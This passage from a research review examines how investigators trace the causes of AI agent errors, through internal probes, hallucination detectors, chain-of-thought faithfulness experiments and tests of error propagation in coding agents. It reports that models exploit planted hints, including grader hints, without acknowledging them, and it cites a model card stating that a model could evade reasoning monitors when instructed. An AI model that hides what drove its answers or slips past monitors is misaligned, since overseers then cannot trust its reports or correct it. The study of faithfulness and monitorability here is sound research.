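Bhatia and colleagues tested their method on four small models with between 135 million and about 1 billion parameters, using pairs of prompts where a small cue determines the right meaning. Another language model rated how faithfully each explanation described what had happened, and gave their method an average of 0.71, against 0.59 for the best alternative. But the judge saw only the prompt, the answer, the correct label and the explanation. Without access to the model's activity, it could recognise a plausible explanation but couldn't check whether it was true. A map of related words also can't show by itself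 that their co-occurrence in the training text caused the error.

The two accounts could both be true. If "dose" and "milligrams" often occur together, the association would raise the logit for "milligrams", which would also raise the commit-abstain margin. An investigator could test this by weakening the association inside the model and measuring both which unit it chooses and its tendency to abstain. If the model then wrote "grams" with the same confidence, the association would explain the choice of unit but not the failure to abstain.

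### Whether warning signals carry over

Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman (2026), in *CrossHallu*, tested whether a hallucination detector built from a model's internal activity still works in another language or on other questions. They used six models that can write both English and Arabic. For each answer, they recorded how the residual stream and the attention patterns changed between layers and how probable the model's tokens were. They then trained a small classifier on these measurements to pick out the hallucinations, using labels from GPT-4o.

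The language test used the English originals and Arabic translations of 772 questions from TruthfulQA, a question set built around common misconceptions. The table gives the AUROC for each combination of training and test language.

| Model | Train English, test English | Train Arabic, test English | Train Arabic, test Arabic | Train English, test Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allam | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.51 |
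| Silma | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.79 | 0.43 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Ministral | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Aya | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.73 |

For Silma, a hallucination detector trained in one language and tested in the other does slightly worse than chance. For Phi-4-mini, it does about as well as a detector trained in the test language, which contradicts the paper's statement that performance always drops. Aya's detector transfers well from English to Arabic but poorly from Arabic to English. These differences would be hard to explain if each model had a single internal sign of hallucination that didn't depend on language.

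Results were similarly uneven when Alansari and colleagues trained detectors on one of two Arabic question sets, TruthfulQA and HalluScore, and tested them on the other. For four of the six models, a detector trained on TruthfulQA did better on HalluScore than one trained on HalluScore itself. For all six, a detector trained on HalluScore did worse on TruthfulQA than one trained on TruthfulQA. The researchers suggest that HalluScore is more ambiguous and so provides noisier training data.

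The classifier from *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* transferred more consistently. Without further training, it beat the models' own margins on two new datasets. It did so again when the researchers repeated the whole procedure on two models with 27 and 35 billion parameters. The average gain was 6.9 percentage points. But this was an easier test of transfer, because the task was still to separate answerable from unanswerable questions. Moving a detector from quiz questions to an agent's tool calls would be a much larger change.

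### When an agent's information doesn't settle its action

*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied an agent running on gpt-oss-20b that had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal in a small maze drawn in text. The agent made 3,194 decisions over 200 runs. At each decision it saw the whole maze and whether it held the key, but nothing from earlier steps.

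Probes on the model's activity before it began reasoning always detected correctly whether it had the key. They found its exact position only 35 per cent of the time, but were within one square of it in 96 per cent of cases. To test whether the agent acted on this information, the researchers first inferred from its own choices how much it valued each position. They then compared the move it made with the best move available:

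*R* = expected value of the best move − expected value of the move it made

The *belief-action gap*, *R*, is an expectation over all the positions where the agent might be, according to the probes. It is zero when the agent makes the best move by its own inferred values, given what the probes detect.

Averaged over all decisions, the gap fell from 0.467 before the agent reasoned to 0.268 afterwards, so reasoning seemed to bring its moves into line with its information. Clearer information doesn't explain the change, since the probes found the exact position only 13 per cent of the time after reasoning. The size of the gap is uncertain because it depends on the inferred values, which predicted the agent's moves poorly. On positions the researchers had held back for testing, these values predicted 29 per cent of moves before reasoning and 45 per cent afterwards, compared with 25 per cent for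 a random guess among four directions. Part of the fall in the gap could reflect the better fit of the second set of values.

Three decisions in which the agent walked into a wall are more direct examples. When the researchers asked the model separately whether the way was blocked, it correctly answered yes. But the question may have drawn out information that the model hadn't used when it moved, so asking about a fact afterwards has the same weakness as a probe.

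The researchers therefore tried to change the agent's move by changing the model's internal activity. They worked on up to 12 tokens at the end of the reasoning, where a probe could predict quite well how settled the agent was on a move. Adding a pattern associated with a particular direction produced a move in that direction in 3.6 per cent of cases, the same rate as adding a random pattern. Replacing all the activity at those tokens with activity from another decision worked in 20.8 per cent of cases at the best layer. Changing the written reasoning was much more effective.

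Okcu and colleagues avoid concluding that the model ignored the information. Their probe measured how settled the agent was on a decision, whereas the steering was meant to change the decision itself. A pattern that reveals how settled the agent is doesn't necessarily control what it decides. The edits also left the earlier reasoning intact, so the model could presumably still get the original decision from that reasoning.

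### A web agent and its imaginary buttons

The agent in the maze started afresh at every step, but most agents carry a growing history from step to step. Aghzal, Geva and colleagues argue in *Toward Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Agents* that this makes current methods much less useful. These methods work best when a few components produce a behaviour, when researchers can compare two nearly identical inputs, and when everything that affects the outcome is inside the model. A run on a live website may meet none of these conditions. In the drug-trial run, for instance, the mistake came at step 3, so patching activity at step 9 might reveal only attention heads that correctly copied "mg" from the column heading.

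Aghzal and colleagues tested their argument on a web agent running on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. At each step the agent received a list of the actions available on the page and had to choose one. Of its 2,071 actions over 300 episodes, 32.6 per cent weren't on the list. For example, when asked to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on CarMax, it tried to type into a search box that didn't exist. In such cases the model's later layers often settled on words like "Search" or "Explore", which suggests that the model had a general strategy and named the button that the strategy required.

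No small group of components seemed responsible. The researchers could make the agent go wrong by amplifying individual MLP layers tenfold, but the results included garbled strings that looked nothing like its natural mistakes. They also tried many combinations of stronger attention heads and weaker MLP layers. The best combination corrected 8.9 per cent of the imaginary actions and spoiled 2.4 per cent of the valid ones. At those rates, applying it to all 2,071 actions would correct about 60 and spoil about 34.

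Activation patching showed that the list of available actions influenced the result, but not which property of the list mattered. One test is to delete the action that the agent chose and see whether it invents one instead. Aghzal and colleagues report that the agent did so only 38 per cent of the time and otherwise picked another valid action. After a single changed step, the two runs had also reached such different pages that the researchers could no longer compare them.

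In one experiment, a probe could predict an imaginary action from the model's activity before the model wrote anything, with an AUROC of 0.80. The researchers then trained a probe at the point where the agent starts to name a page element, and steered the model at that point using the pattern the probe had learned. This corrected up to 85 per cent of the imaginary actions and spoiled 7 per cent of the valid ones. When they presented the list of page elements as numbered text instead of JSON, a structured data format, steering corrected only 58 per cent. The pattern evidently depended partly on the layout, but steering with it still had a substantial effect.

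This complicates the claim that current methods fall short for agents. Aghzal and colleagues reply that the steering shows a causal role at that point without identifying which components or parts of the input are responsible. That is fair, but a developer who only wants the agent to choose fewer actions that aren't on the list may not need to know which they are. The study also provides less evidence about whole runs than its argument requires. An action that isn't on the list is visible within a single step, and the probe read activity from the same step. The researchers suggest that earlier steps may have contributed, but the result doesn't show that the agent had already settled on its strategy by then. To show this, they would have to change the activity at one step and follow its effect through later ones, which is difficult on a website that responds differently each time.

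In the drug-trial run, steering at step 9 might make the agent write "micrograms" and correct the report, but the saved file would still have the wrong heading, "dose_mg", and the next agent to open the file would read it.

Most of this evidence comes from open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. Lindsey and colleagues could study the internal workings of a commercial model because they worked for the company that made it. Outside investigators can't switch off the components of a commercial agent's model, so they have to experiment on its text.

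## Experiments on the reasoning an agent writes down

When Okcu and colleagues tried to redirect their maze agent, changing its written reasoning worked far better than editing its internal activity. Reasoning text can therefore help to cause an action, but it may not accurately describe the cause. In the drug-trial run, for example, the agent's sentence about the protocol may have influenced its report without accurately describing where the unit came from.

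Researchers test whether a model's written reasoning gives a true account of what caused its answer by planting a cause and checking whether the model mentions it. They also alter the reasoning to see whether it influences the answer. Most of these experiments use models that answer multiple-choice questions without tools, because such answers are easy to compare.

### Planting a hint

In a hint test, researchers ask a model a question and record its answer, say C. They then ask again with a hint that points to a different option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B. If the model switches to B, they assume the hint caused the switch and check whether the model's reasoning mentions the hint.

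Turpin, Michael and colleagues ran an early version in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They put biasing features in the prompt, such as a pattern in the positions of the correct answers. The models' answers followed the bias, but their reasoning gave other justifications. Because the researchers deliberately changed the prompt, they have causal evidence that the bias affected the answer. The essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* still calls the method observational, because nobody edited the reasoning. The result rules out the simplest picture, in which a question affects the answer only through what the reasoning says.

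In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues tested models trained to reason at length. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent, as Young reports in *Lie to Me* (2026). In a related experiment, reinforcement learning (training by reward) made models exploit hints more often, but they acknowledged doing so less than 2 per cent of the time.

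Young ran a similar test on 12 open models with 498 questions and six kinds of hint. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. On average, models acknowledged 69.7 per cent of the hints that changed their answers. The rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent, nearly twice its score in the earlier study. Young suggests that its score was higher because his hints were more explicit and his judge was more lenient, and that the model may also have changed.

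The kind of hint also mattered:

| Hint | Acknowledged when it changed the answer |
|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 35.5% |
| A professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question lists this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% |

Models may mention dubious hints more often because their training encourages them to flag ethical problems. Young also cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 per cent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones. If that pattern extends to agents, their reasoning will often leave out ordinary influences such as the column heading in the drug-trial run.

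These rates depend heavily on the judge. A second procedure, which searched for keywords and sent unclear cases to three other models, gave an overall rate of 82.6 per cent and a rate of 97.3 per cent for the professor hint. A keyword search can't separate reasoning that relies on the professor's opinion from reasoning that only mentions the professor. Young says that the ranking of the models stays stable across the two procedures, but in his results Qwen3.5-27B moves from seventh place to first and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think falls from third to ninth.

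Some of the switches may also be due to chance, since each model answered each question only once without a hint. One of the six hints only reordered the options, and models switched to the target answer in 186 of those runs. There were 650 switches in the same number of runs with the hint about a previous answer. If around 186 of these were also due to chance, then in more than a quarter of them the hint had not influenced the answer and the model had no influence to acknowledge.

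### Cutting, corrupting and resampling

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham, Chen and colleagues altered the written reasoning of a model with 175 billion parameters. They collected 100 samples of reasoning for each question. To find out whether the model had settled on an answer early, they cut the reasoning off after each sentence in turn and asked for an answer immediately. In another test, they replaced one sentence with a mistaken version, let the model continue from there, and asked for its answer.

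In one question, 30 per cent of a population own a television, and 24 per cent of those owners have at least four. The model correctly calculated that 7.2 per cent of the population have at least four. When the researchers changed 24 to 20 in its reasoning, it arrived at 6 per cent, which wasn't an option, and chose 4.67 per cent instead.

The table gives results for five of the eight question sets. The middle columns show how often the answer changed, averaged over the places where the researchers cut the reasoning or inserted a mistake.

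| Question set | Changed after a cut | Changed after a mistake | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 44% | 52% | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 26% | 31% | 42% | 43% |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 12% | 23% | 71% | 66% |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 11% | 20% | 59% | 63% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 2% | 7% | 96% | 96% |

The reasoning strongly influenced the algebra answers but hardly affected the school science answers. On LogiQA, it often changed the answer but raised accuracy by only one point, so how much reasoning influences answers does not show how much it improves them.

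Lanham and colleagues also tested whether written reasoning helps for reasons unrelated to its meaning. It might help because a longer text gives the model more computation before it answers, so they replaced the reasoning with strings of dots, but the dots didn't improve accuracy. The wording might also contain a hidden code, so they had another model paraphrase the reasoning, and accuracy stayed about the same. These results make both explanations less likely, but they don't show that the reasoning describes the model's computation, which the researchers acknowledge they had no independent way to observe.

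Larger models seemed to depend less on their reasoning. On seven of the eight question sets, reasoning changed a 13-billion-parameter model's answer more often than it changed the 175-billion-parameter model's. On addition problems, reliance on reasoning fell as the models got larger and as the sums got easier. These models all came from a single proprietary family, and *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* examines whether the pattern holds for other models.

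*Thought Anchors* (2025) tests individual sentences without planting a mistake. The researchers go back to just before a sentence, let the model write new continuations, and compare the answers with those it gives when the sentence stays. In two models derived from DeepSeek-R1, sentences that set out a plan or dealt with uncertainty affected the answer more than sentences that did a calculation or recalled a fact. The calculations may still have been needed, because a model that loses one may redo it a few lines later.

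### Easy and hard questions

*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) examined how difficulty affects the role of reasoning. Jia and Mu took questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three steps, altered one step, deleted everything after it, and had the model continue from there. They might change a number or insert a confident claim that a wrong option was right. The model could then ignore the error, explicitly correct it, or follow it to a wrong answer.

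Their main experiment used Gemma-2-9B-IT and 21,238 continuations. They measured difficulty by the model's own accuracy on each question set.

| Question set | Accuracy | Ignored the error | Corrected it | Followed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| BBH (hard reasoning tasks) | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

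GSM8K had numerical alterations while the other two had verbal ones, so Jia and Mu tried both kinds on easy and hard arithmetic. The model followed numerical errors 3.9 per cent of the time on GSM8K and 64.5 per cent of the time on a set of multistep arithmetic problems. It followed verbal errors 6.5 and 18.6 per cent of the time, respectively.

In a statistical model of all the results, difficulty accounted for 98.8 per cent of the explained variation and the kind of alteration for 0.8 per cent. That split probably understates the importance of the alteration. Switching from a verbal to a numerical error raised the rate by 46 percentage points on the hard arithmetic problems, which were also alone in the highest difficulty level of the statistical model. The comparison among 29 MMLU subjects is more convincing, because the question format and alterations were the same throughout. The language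 model followed the error in 7.5 per cent of cases for high-school psychology and 53.7 per cent for global facts.

Two people checked a sample of the labels and always agreed on whether the model had followed the error. But in a random subset, they found that it had followed the error in only 24 per cent of BBH cases, compared with the paper's 44 per cent. Their rates were 15 per cent for MMLU and zero for GSM8K, so the trend remains but is less steep.

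Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct showed the same trend, with rates of 12.4, 62.8 and 65.5 per cent on the three question sets. A smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1 followed far fewer errors (5.1, 2.7 and 16.8 per cent), perhaps because its training had taught it to check its work. Today's agents mostly run on models trained to reason, so the DeepSeek result may be more representative of them, although it comes from only 1,603 continuations.

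The model can presumably work out the answer to an easy question again from the question itself, but on a hard one it may depend on the altered step or be unable to detect the error. The text influences the answer in both cases, but Jia and Mu point out that their test can't establish whether the model's original reasoning matched its internal computation.

### When the answer stays the same

*Project Ariadne* uses a similar intervention to argue that much of the reasoning an agent writes down has little effect on its answer. An agent running on GPT-4o answers a question, and a second model rewrites its first reasoning step to mean the opposite. The agent continues from the rewritten step, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet rates how similar the new answer is to the old one. If the contradiction is strong and the answers are still nearly the same, the case counts as a violation. The share of violations,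 or *violation density*, was 0.767.

That figure comes from 30 traces, although the description of the experiment mentions 500 queries. The paper also reports violation rates of 92 per cent for general knowledge, 96 per cent for science and 20 per cent for mathematics. Those rates can't all come from the same 30 traces, because together they require at least 40. The questions covered subjects such as geography, climate and arithmetic, so the results provide little evidence about why agents choose particular tools or actions.

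The paper concludes that the reasoning had no real part in producing the unchanged answers, but in some cases later reasoning may have restored the original answer. In the paper's main example, a rewritten step denied that humans are warming the climate, and the agent still gave almost exactly its original answer. A careful reasoner would do the same after noticing the false premise, and the paper reports that the agent often identified the contradiction in later steps and returned to its original view.

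Counting explicit corrections wouldn't fully solve the problem, because a model may notice an error and recover from it without comment. Jia and Mu had a judge model sort the cases where their model had recovered. The share it classed as silently ignoring the error ranged from 4 to 89 per cent, depending on the judge's instructions. Human readers agreed most with the judge's classifications under the instructions that gave 89 per cent, so most recoveries were probably silent, though this doesn't show whether the model noticed the error.

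Cutting the reasoning short avoids this problem, since there is no planted error to notice. Lanham and colleagues found that cutting it short almost never changed answers to easy science questions. This supports *Project Ariadne*'s broad conclusion that models can answer familiar factual questions without their written reasoning, though the model they tested was older and had no tools. Even so, a model may use its reasoning when it's available and reach the same answer another way when it isn't. Suppose an investigator edits step 9 of the drug-trial run to say that the protocol gives micrograms, and the agent still reports milligrams. The column heading alone may have been enough to produce that answer, whether or not the original sentence also contributed.

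### Influence without a mention

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that reasoning isn't necessarily unfaithful because it omits a hint that influenced the answer. Any short explanation leaves things out, they argue, so it may be incomplete without being false. In their hint tests on three small models, the reasoning didn't mention the hint for at least 80 per cent of the answers that the hint influenced. When they replaced that reasoning with three dots, the answer changed in more than 20 per cent of cases in many settings, and in 60 per cent in one, so reasoning that failed the hint test could still affect the answer.

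They also split the hint's effect into two parts. Let *p*(*x*, *c*) be the probability of the hinted answer when the model reads prompt *x* and reasoning *c*. The subscript *h* marks the prompt that contains the hint and the reasoning the model wrote after reading that prompt.

Direct effect = average of *p*(*x*ₕ, *c*) − *p*(*x*, *c*)

Indirect effect = average of *p*(*x*, *c*ₕ) − *p*(*x*, *c*)

Suppose the hinted answer normally has a probability of 10 per cent. Adding the hint while keeping the original reasoning raises it to 30 per cent, a direct effect of 20 points. Leaving out the hint but inserting the reasoning it prompted raises the probability from 10 to 45 per cent, an indirect effect of 35 points. With the professor hint, Zaman and Srivastava found a positive indirect effect for every small model and question set, even though the reasoning never mentioned the hint.

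This shows that the reasoning passed on some of the hint's influence, but not that it accurately described why the model chose the answer. A model might settle on B because of the professor, write a plausible argument for B, and then read that argument when it answers. The indirect effect would then be large even though the justification was made up. Lanham and colleagues noticed that their model almost always stated its answer near the end of its reasoning, and this statement could pass the answer on without any argument.

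Zaman and Srivastava also sampled each response many times and measured the chance that at least one of *k* samples mentioned the hint. For Gemma 3 4B with the professor hint, the chance rose to nearly 90 per cent at *k* = 16. They take the increase as evidence of incomplete reasoning, but the chance of at least one mention cannot fall as samples are added. A model that mentions the hint at random 13 per cent of the time would also reach about 89 per cent after 16 samples. Only 36 per cent of the mentions reported by their automated judge were real, and it found just 31 per cent of the real ones. Their results on the influence of reasoning held when they kept only text that contained none of the hint's words.

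They seem right in their narrower claim that not mentioning a cause doesn't by itself make the reasoning unfaithful. But for tracing, an account that omits the deciding cause can mislead an investigator almost as badly as a false one.

### Judging a single piece of reasoning

An investigator usually wants to know whether one particular piece of reasoning is faithful, not how often a model's reasoning is unfaithful. *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests methods for deciding this on more than 1,000 examples. Two experts read reasoning from four models and looked for signs of unfaithfulness, such as skipped steps or selective explanations. Their agreement was high, with a kappa between 0.81 and 0.97 depending on the subject (1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

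The experts judged the reasoning unfaithful for 185 of 790 correct answers (23 per cent) and 204 of 393 wrong ones (52 per cent). A correct answer is therefore some, but not strong, evidence of faithful reasoning. On algebra questions, Qwen2.5-7B was more accurate than Llama 3.1 8B (88.6 against 75.3 per cent), but its reasoning was unfaithful slightly more often (26 against 22 per cent).

These labels record how the reasoning looks to an expert, since nobody could observe the internal process. An expert may flag a skipped step when the model was only being brief, or miss a false explanation that reads well. In the drug-trial run, the agent's sentence about the protocol has no visible flaw, and a reader would need the log to discover that the agent never opened the protocol. The eleven automatic detection methods that Shen and colleagues tested have the same limitation, because they were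 scored on how well they agreed with the experts.

### Whether imperfect reasoning is still informative

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argues in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) that reasoning can be useful without being a complete account, and that it may contain enough information for developers to monitor models in practice. METR compares reasoning text to a scratchpad that a model uses to plan or to keep track of a long calculation. If a task is too hard without the scratchpad, some of the information that determines the answer has to appear there. METR modified the earlier hint tests and found that models were almost always faithful when using the hint required written reasoning.

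The experiments on editing reasoning fit this view. Altering the text had the largest effects on algebra and multistep arithmetic, and the smallest on easy factual questions. Hint tests mostly use hints that the model can follow without working through steps, so their results may be too pessimistic for harder tasks.

Jia and Mu reply that monitoring can fail on easy tasks, because the written reasoning may have little to do with the answer, and on hard tasks, because the model may act on a mistake before anyone can intervene. The second problem matters less to an investigator who reads the log afterwards. In fact, an error that passes through the written reasoning is easier to trace than one that doesn't.

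The problem with easy tasks is more serious, because many consequential actions need no written reasoning. Writing "milligrams" at step 3, for example, took a single guess. In September 2026, OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra-class models could evade its monitoring of their reasoning when instructed to, perhaps mainly on tasks that need less reasoning. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model card, which reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability.

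Monitoring is also a less demanding use than explanation. A monitor succeeds if the text contains a warning sign, even when the stated reasons are wrong, whereas an explanation has to identify the right cause. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used reasoning text also treated it as a way to interpret the model. The share was higher among medical papers (16 of 42) and papers on autonomous systems (17 of 27). METR's argument gives these papers only limited support, because text can contain the calculation a task required without showing why the model chose that calculation or trusted its inputs.

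### Reading an agent's stated reasons

An agent's stated reason for an action is best treated as a hypothesis about what caused the action. It deserves more weight when the task required the agent to write out its working and when the reason refers to something that can be confirmed in the log. The protocol explanation at step 9 doesn't refer to anything that can be confirmed there.

If the log does support the stated reason, an investigator can edit the reason and replay the run from there, with unedited replays as a baseline. If the action doesn't change, she should check whether the agent corrected the edit or had the same information elsewhere in its history. She should also test causes the agent didn't mention, since hint tests show that models often leave them out. In the drug-trial run, she would change the column heading as well as the sentence about the protocol.

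With commercial models, an outside investigator often has only a summary of the reasoning and the agent's final report. Young's keyword search found a mention of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the models' reasoning but 28.6 per cent of their final answers. For gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Young describes this as suppression, but the models may have kept their answers short because nobody had asked them to list their influences. Either way, a final report that doesn't mention an influence is weak evidence that the influence was absent.

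## Experiments that change what an agent has read or said

In the drug-trial run, the false statement "Doses are in milligrams" stayed in the agent's history from step 3 onwards. To find out whether such a statement affects later steps, researchers keep the task the same and change something the agent wrote, something a tool returned, or the files the agent works on.

The change can be as small as one value in a tool call. For *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026), researchers intercepted an agent's first tool call and replaced one value before the tool ran, for example changing London to Manchester. The agent then read a result for the wrong city. It could not reject the altered request and could only notice that the result looked wrong.

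### Earlier mistakes and later ones

A longer run gives a model more chances to make a mistake, even if its accuracy at each step stays constant. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested whether it does. They gave models a list of common words, each with a number between −99 and 99. At each turn the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. It didn't need to plan or recall any facts, and all but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet by turn 15, even Qwen3-32B, the best open model in the test, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

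The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. An early mistake therefore didn't count against later turns, but accuracy still fell as the runs went on.

Either the growing length of the history or the mistakes in it could explain why accuracy falls during a run. The two increase together in an ordinary run, so Sinha and colleagues gave the models artificial records of earlier turns, with a chosen share of wrong answers, and measured accuracy at turn 100. All the records were equally long, so any difference in accuracy between them had to come from the errors. If accuracy was lower than at the first turn even with an error-free record, length was the likely reason.

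Both the length of the record and the errors in it affected accuracy. Many models did worse at turn 100 than at turn 1 even when the record had no errors. Much larger models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfect with an error-free record, but they too became less accurate as the share of errors rose. The researchers call this effect of earlier errors *self-conditioning*, and suggest that a model trained to continue text in the most likely way will follow a series of mistakes with more mistakes.

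In the drug-trial run, the error spread because the agent used the false unit. In the adding task, the model had the correct number for each new word in its context and still became more likely to get the sum wrong. A false statement can therefore cause a later error through its content, or by making the model more prone to error in general. An investigator who looks only for steps that reuse the false statement would miss the second effect.

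Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not show self-conditioning, even when every earlier answer was wrong. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning trained them to produce correct answers instead of likely continuations. Another is that their reasoning from earlier turns had been removed from the history. Keeping only the most recent turns in the history helped models that didn't reason, but this only works if the task doesn't depend on older information.

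Self-conditioning may therefore be less of a problem for agents that run on reasoning models. Sinha and colleagues looked for self-conditioning in more realistic tasks by reading annotated logs of failed runs. They estimated that something similar happened in 20 per cent of failures on GAIA (general research questions), 33 per cent on WebShop (online shopping) and 48 per cent on ALFWorld (household tasks described in text). These figures show only an association, since a hard task could also cause repeated mistakes.

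Agents also recover from many errors. *When to Intervene?* (2026) examined pairs of errors in the same run where the agent had recovered from the first. The agent recovered from the second in 76.0 per cent of cases when both errors were of the same type, and in 47.5 per cent when they were not. A history that contains a mistake and its correction may therefore help the agent later, but the pattern could also arise because some types of error are easier to fix.

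### The same claim from another source

Each message in a chat model's input has a *role* that marks it as coming from the user, a tool or the system that runs the model. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model treats a false claim differently depending on where it seems to come from. They inserted a wrong claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into the model's own reasoning and let it continue for two turns. They kept only the tasks where the model hadn't explicitly corrected the claim, then asked the model to audit its reasoning. In some versions they also added an exact copy of the claim as a user message, a tool result or a system message labelled "memory".

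The experiment tested twelve combinations of model and problem type, drawn from nine models and three kinds of arithmetic and logic problem, with 30 tasks per combination. In ten of the twelve, at least one kind of copy made the model significantly more likely to name the claim and reject it. These increases ranged from 23 to 93 percentage points. Nine combinations still showed a significant increase after a stricter correction for the number of comparisons.

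For two models, the researchers also checked the final answers to the arithmetic problems.

| Model | Where the claim appeared | Named and rejected it | Correct final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | Own reasoning only | 16.7% | 76.7% |
| | Also a user message | 43.3% | 86.7% |
| | Also a tool result | 43.3% | 76.7% |
| | Also "memory" | 70.0% | 80.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Own reasoning only | 0.0% | 70.0% |
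| | Also a user message | 60.0% | 80.0% |
| | Also a tool result | 3.3% | 86.7% |
| | Also "memory" | 86.7% | 56.7% |

None of the changes in final answers was statistically significant. Without any copy, both models usually reached the right answer without mentioning the wrong claim. An uncorrected false statement in a log is therefore weak evidence that the agent relied on it.

Chen and colleagues attribute the effect mainly to the role. Repetition alone doesn't explain it, because a second copy of the claim inside Qwen's own reasoning raised the correction rate only from 16.7 to 23.3 per cent. But the word "memory" seems to have mattered more than the system role. When they replaced the word with a nonsense label in the same kind of message, the rate was 30.0 per cent, slightly below the 33.3 per cent with plain brackets around the claim.

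A separate test used problems that the models had originally solved correctly. Qwen adopted a false claim as its answer 83 per cent of the time when the claim was in its own reasoning, but at most 3.3 per cent of the time when it came from a user, a tool or "memory". The rate for memory rose to 70 per cent when a single sentence told the model to treat the memory as true and not to verify it. The 83 per cent figure is hard to reconcile with the table, where Qwen usually overcame a false claim in its own reasoning, but the two tests used different tasks and instructions.

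An agent may therefore examine a claim it made up less closely than one supplied by a user or tool. A developer could have the harness copy important assumptions into a separate message and ask the model to check them. But somebody would have to choose which assumptions to copy, whereas Chen and colleagues already knew which claim was wrong. Copying also helped little with models that already corrected most errors, and DeepSeek-R1 caught the false claim every time with or without a copy.

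The check would also need to use the right evidence. A model can find an arithmetic mistake by redoing the sum, but the agent in the drug-trial run couldn't have found the wrong unit without opening the data dictionary. Its guess did appear in the later tables as a tool result, but nothing in them contradicted the heading, and nobody had asked the agent to check it.

### Errors left in the files

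The agent in the drug-trial run also renamed a column in a saved file, and deleting its sentence from the history would not change the file. Jin, Tung and colleagues (2026), in *ChainSWE*, measured what happens when coding agents have to build on their own earlier changes. They collected 100 chains of real bugs from 54 Python projects, 304 bugs in total. The bugs in a chain affect overlapping parts of the code, so a poor fix for one can interfere with the next. Seven models worked through the chains under three conditions:

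- *Correct code:* before each bug, the researchers installed the developers' own fixes for all the earlier bugs.
- *Own code:* the agent's earlier changes stayed in place, but each bug began a new conversation.
- *Own code and history:* the agent's earlier changes and the conversation both stayed.

On average, the agents fixed 58.9 per cent of bugs when given correct code, 36.5 per cent when given their own code, and 36.9 per cent when given their own code and history. The table shows how the gap grew along the chain for two of the models.

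| Model | Condition | First bug | Second bug | Third bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Correct code | 61.2% | 70.4% | 75.9% |
| | Own code | 62.5% | 40.5% | 28.2% |
| | Own code and history | 61.9% | 44.7% | 37.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Correct code | 60.0% | 68.0% | 72.0% |
| | Own code | 60.0% | 38.0% | 24.0% |
| | Own code and history | 60.5% | 39.0% | 25.0% |

The conditions gave almost the same result on the first bug, as they should, because the agent hadn't changed anything yet. With correct code, later bugs were no harder than the first, so the decline in the other two conditions must come from what the agents had done to the code. Keeping the conversation helped GPT-5.5 somewhat but made little difference to the other six models. Jin and colleagues explain that the damage is already in the code before the agent starts on the next bug.

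In the simplest of the three set-ups that Jin and colleagues tested, the agent failed 663 times on second and third bugs. In 318 of these cases (48 per cent), the same model fixed the bug when it started from correct code. The researchers attribute all 318 failures to the agent's earlier work, but some may be due to chance. Comparing results on individual first bugs across the conditions would show how often chance changes the outcome.

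Not every such failure followed from a clear mistake, either. Among the failures that the researchers could trace to a single shared file, the earlier fix had changed too little about nine times as often as too much. In one chain, the agent edited the two files that the bug report named, but the developers had also reworked three others that a later test depended on. The researchers acknowledge that some later tests require things that nobody could have inferred from the earlier bug reports.

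*SWE-Milestone* (2026) follows each test that an agent breaks through the later stages of a project, until the agent repairs it or the run ends. With Claude Opus 4.6, faults that spread from earlier stages made up a growing share of the faults in later ones. This fits the results from Jin and colleagues, although *SWE-Milestone* did not include a comparison with correct code.

Errors in an agent's conversation and errors in its files need separate tests because removing one can leave the other in place. Jin and colleagues never combined correct code with the agent's own flawed conversation, so they can't tell whether the conversation alone would have done harm. The adding task can't test the effect of errors in files, because the models had a history but no files or other environment.

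*When Errors Become Memories* (2026) tests whether a model's error reaches later turns through the model's stored memory or through the next question. The researchers create four versions of the conversation, in which the error enters through the memory, the question, both or neither.

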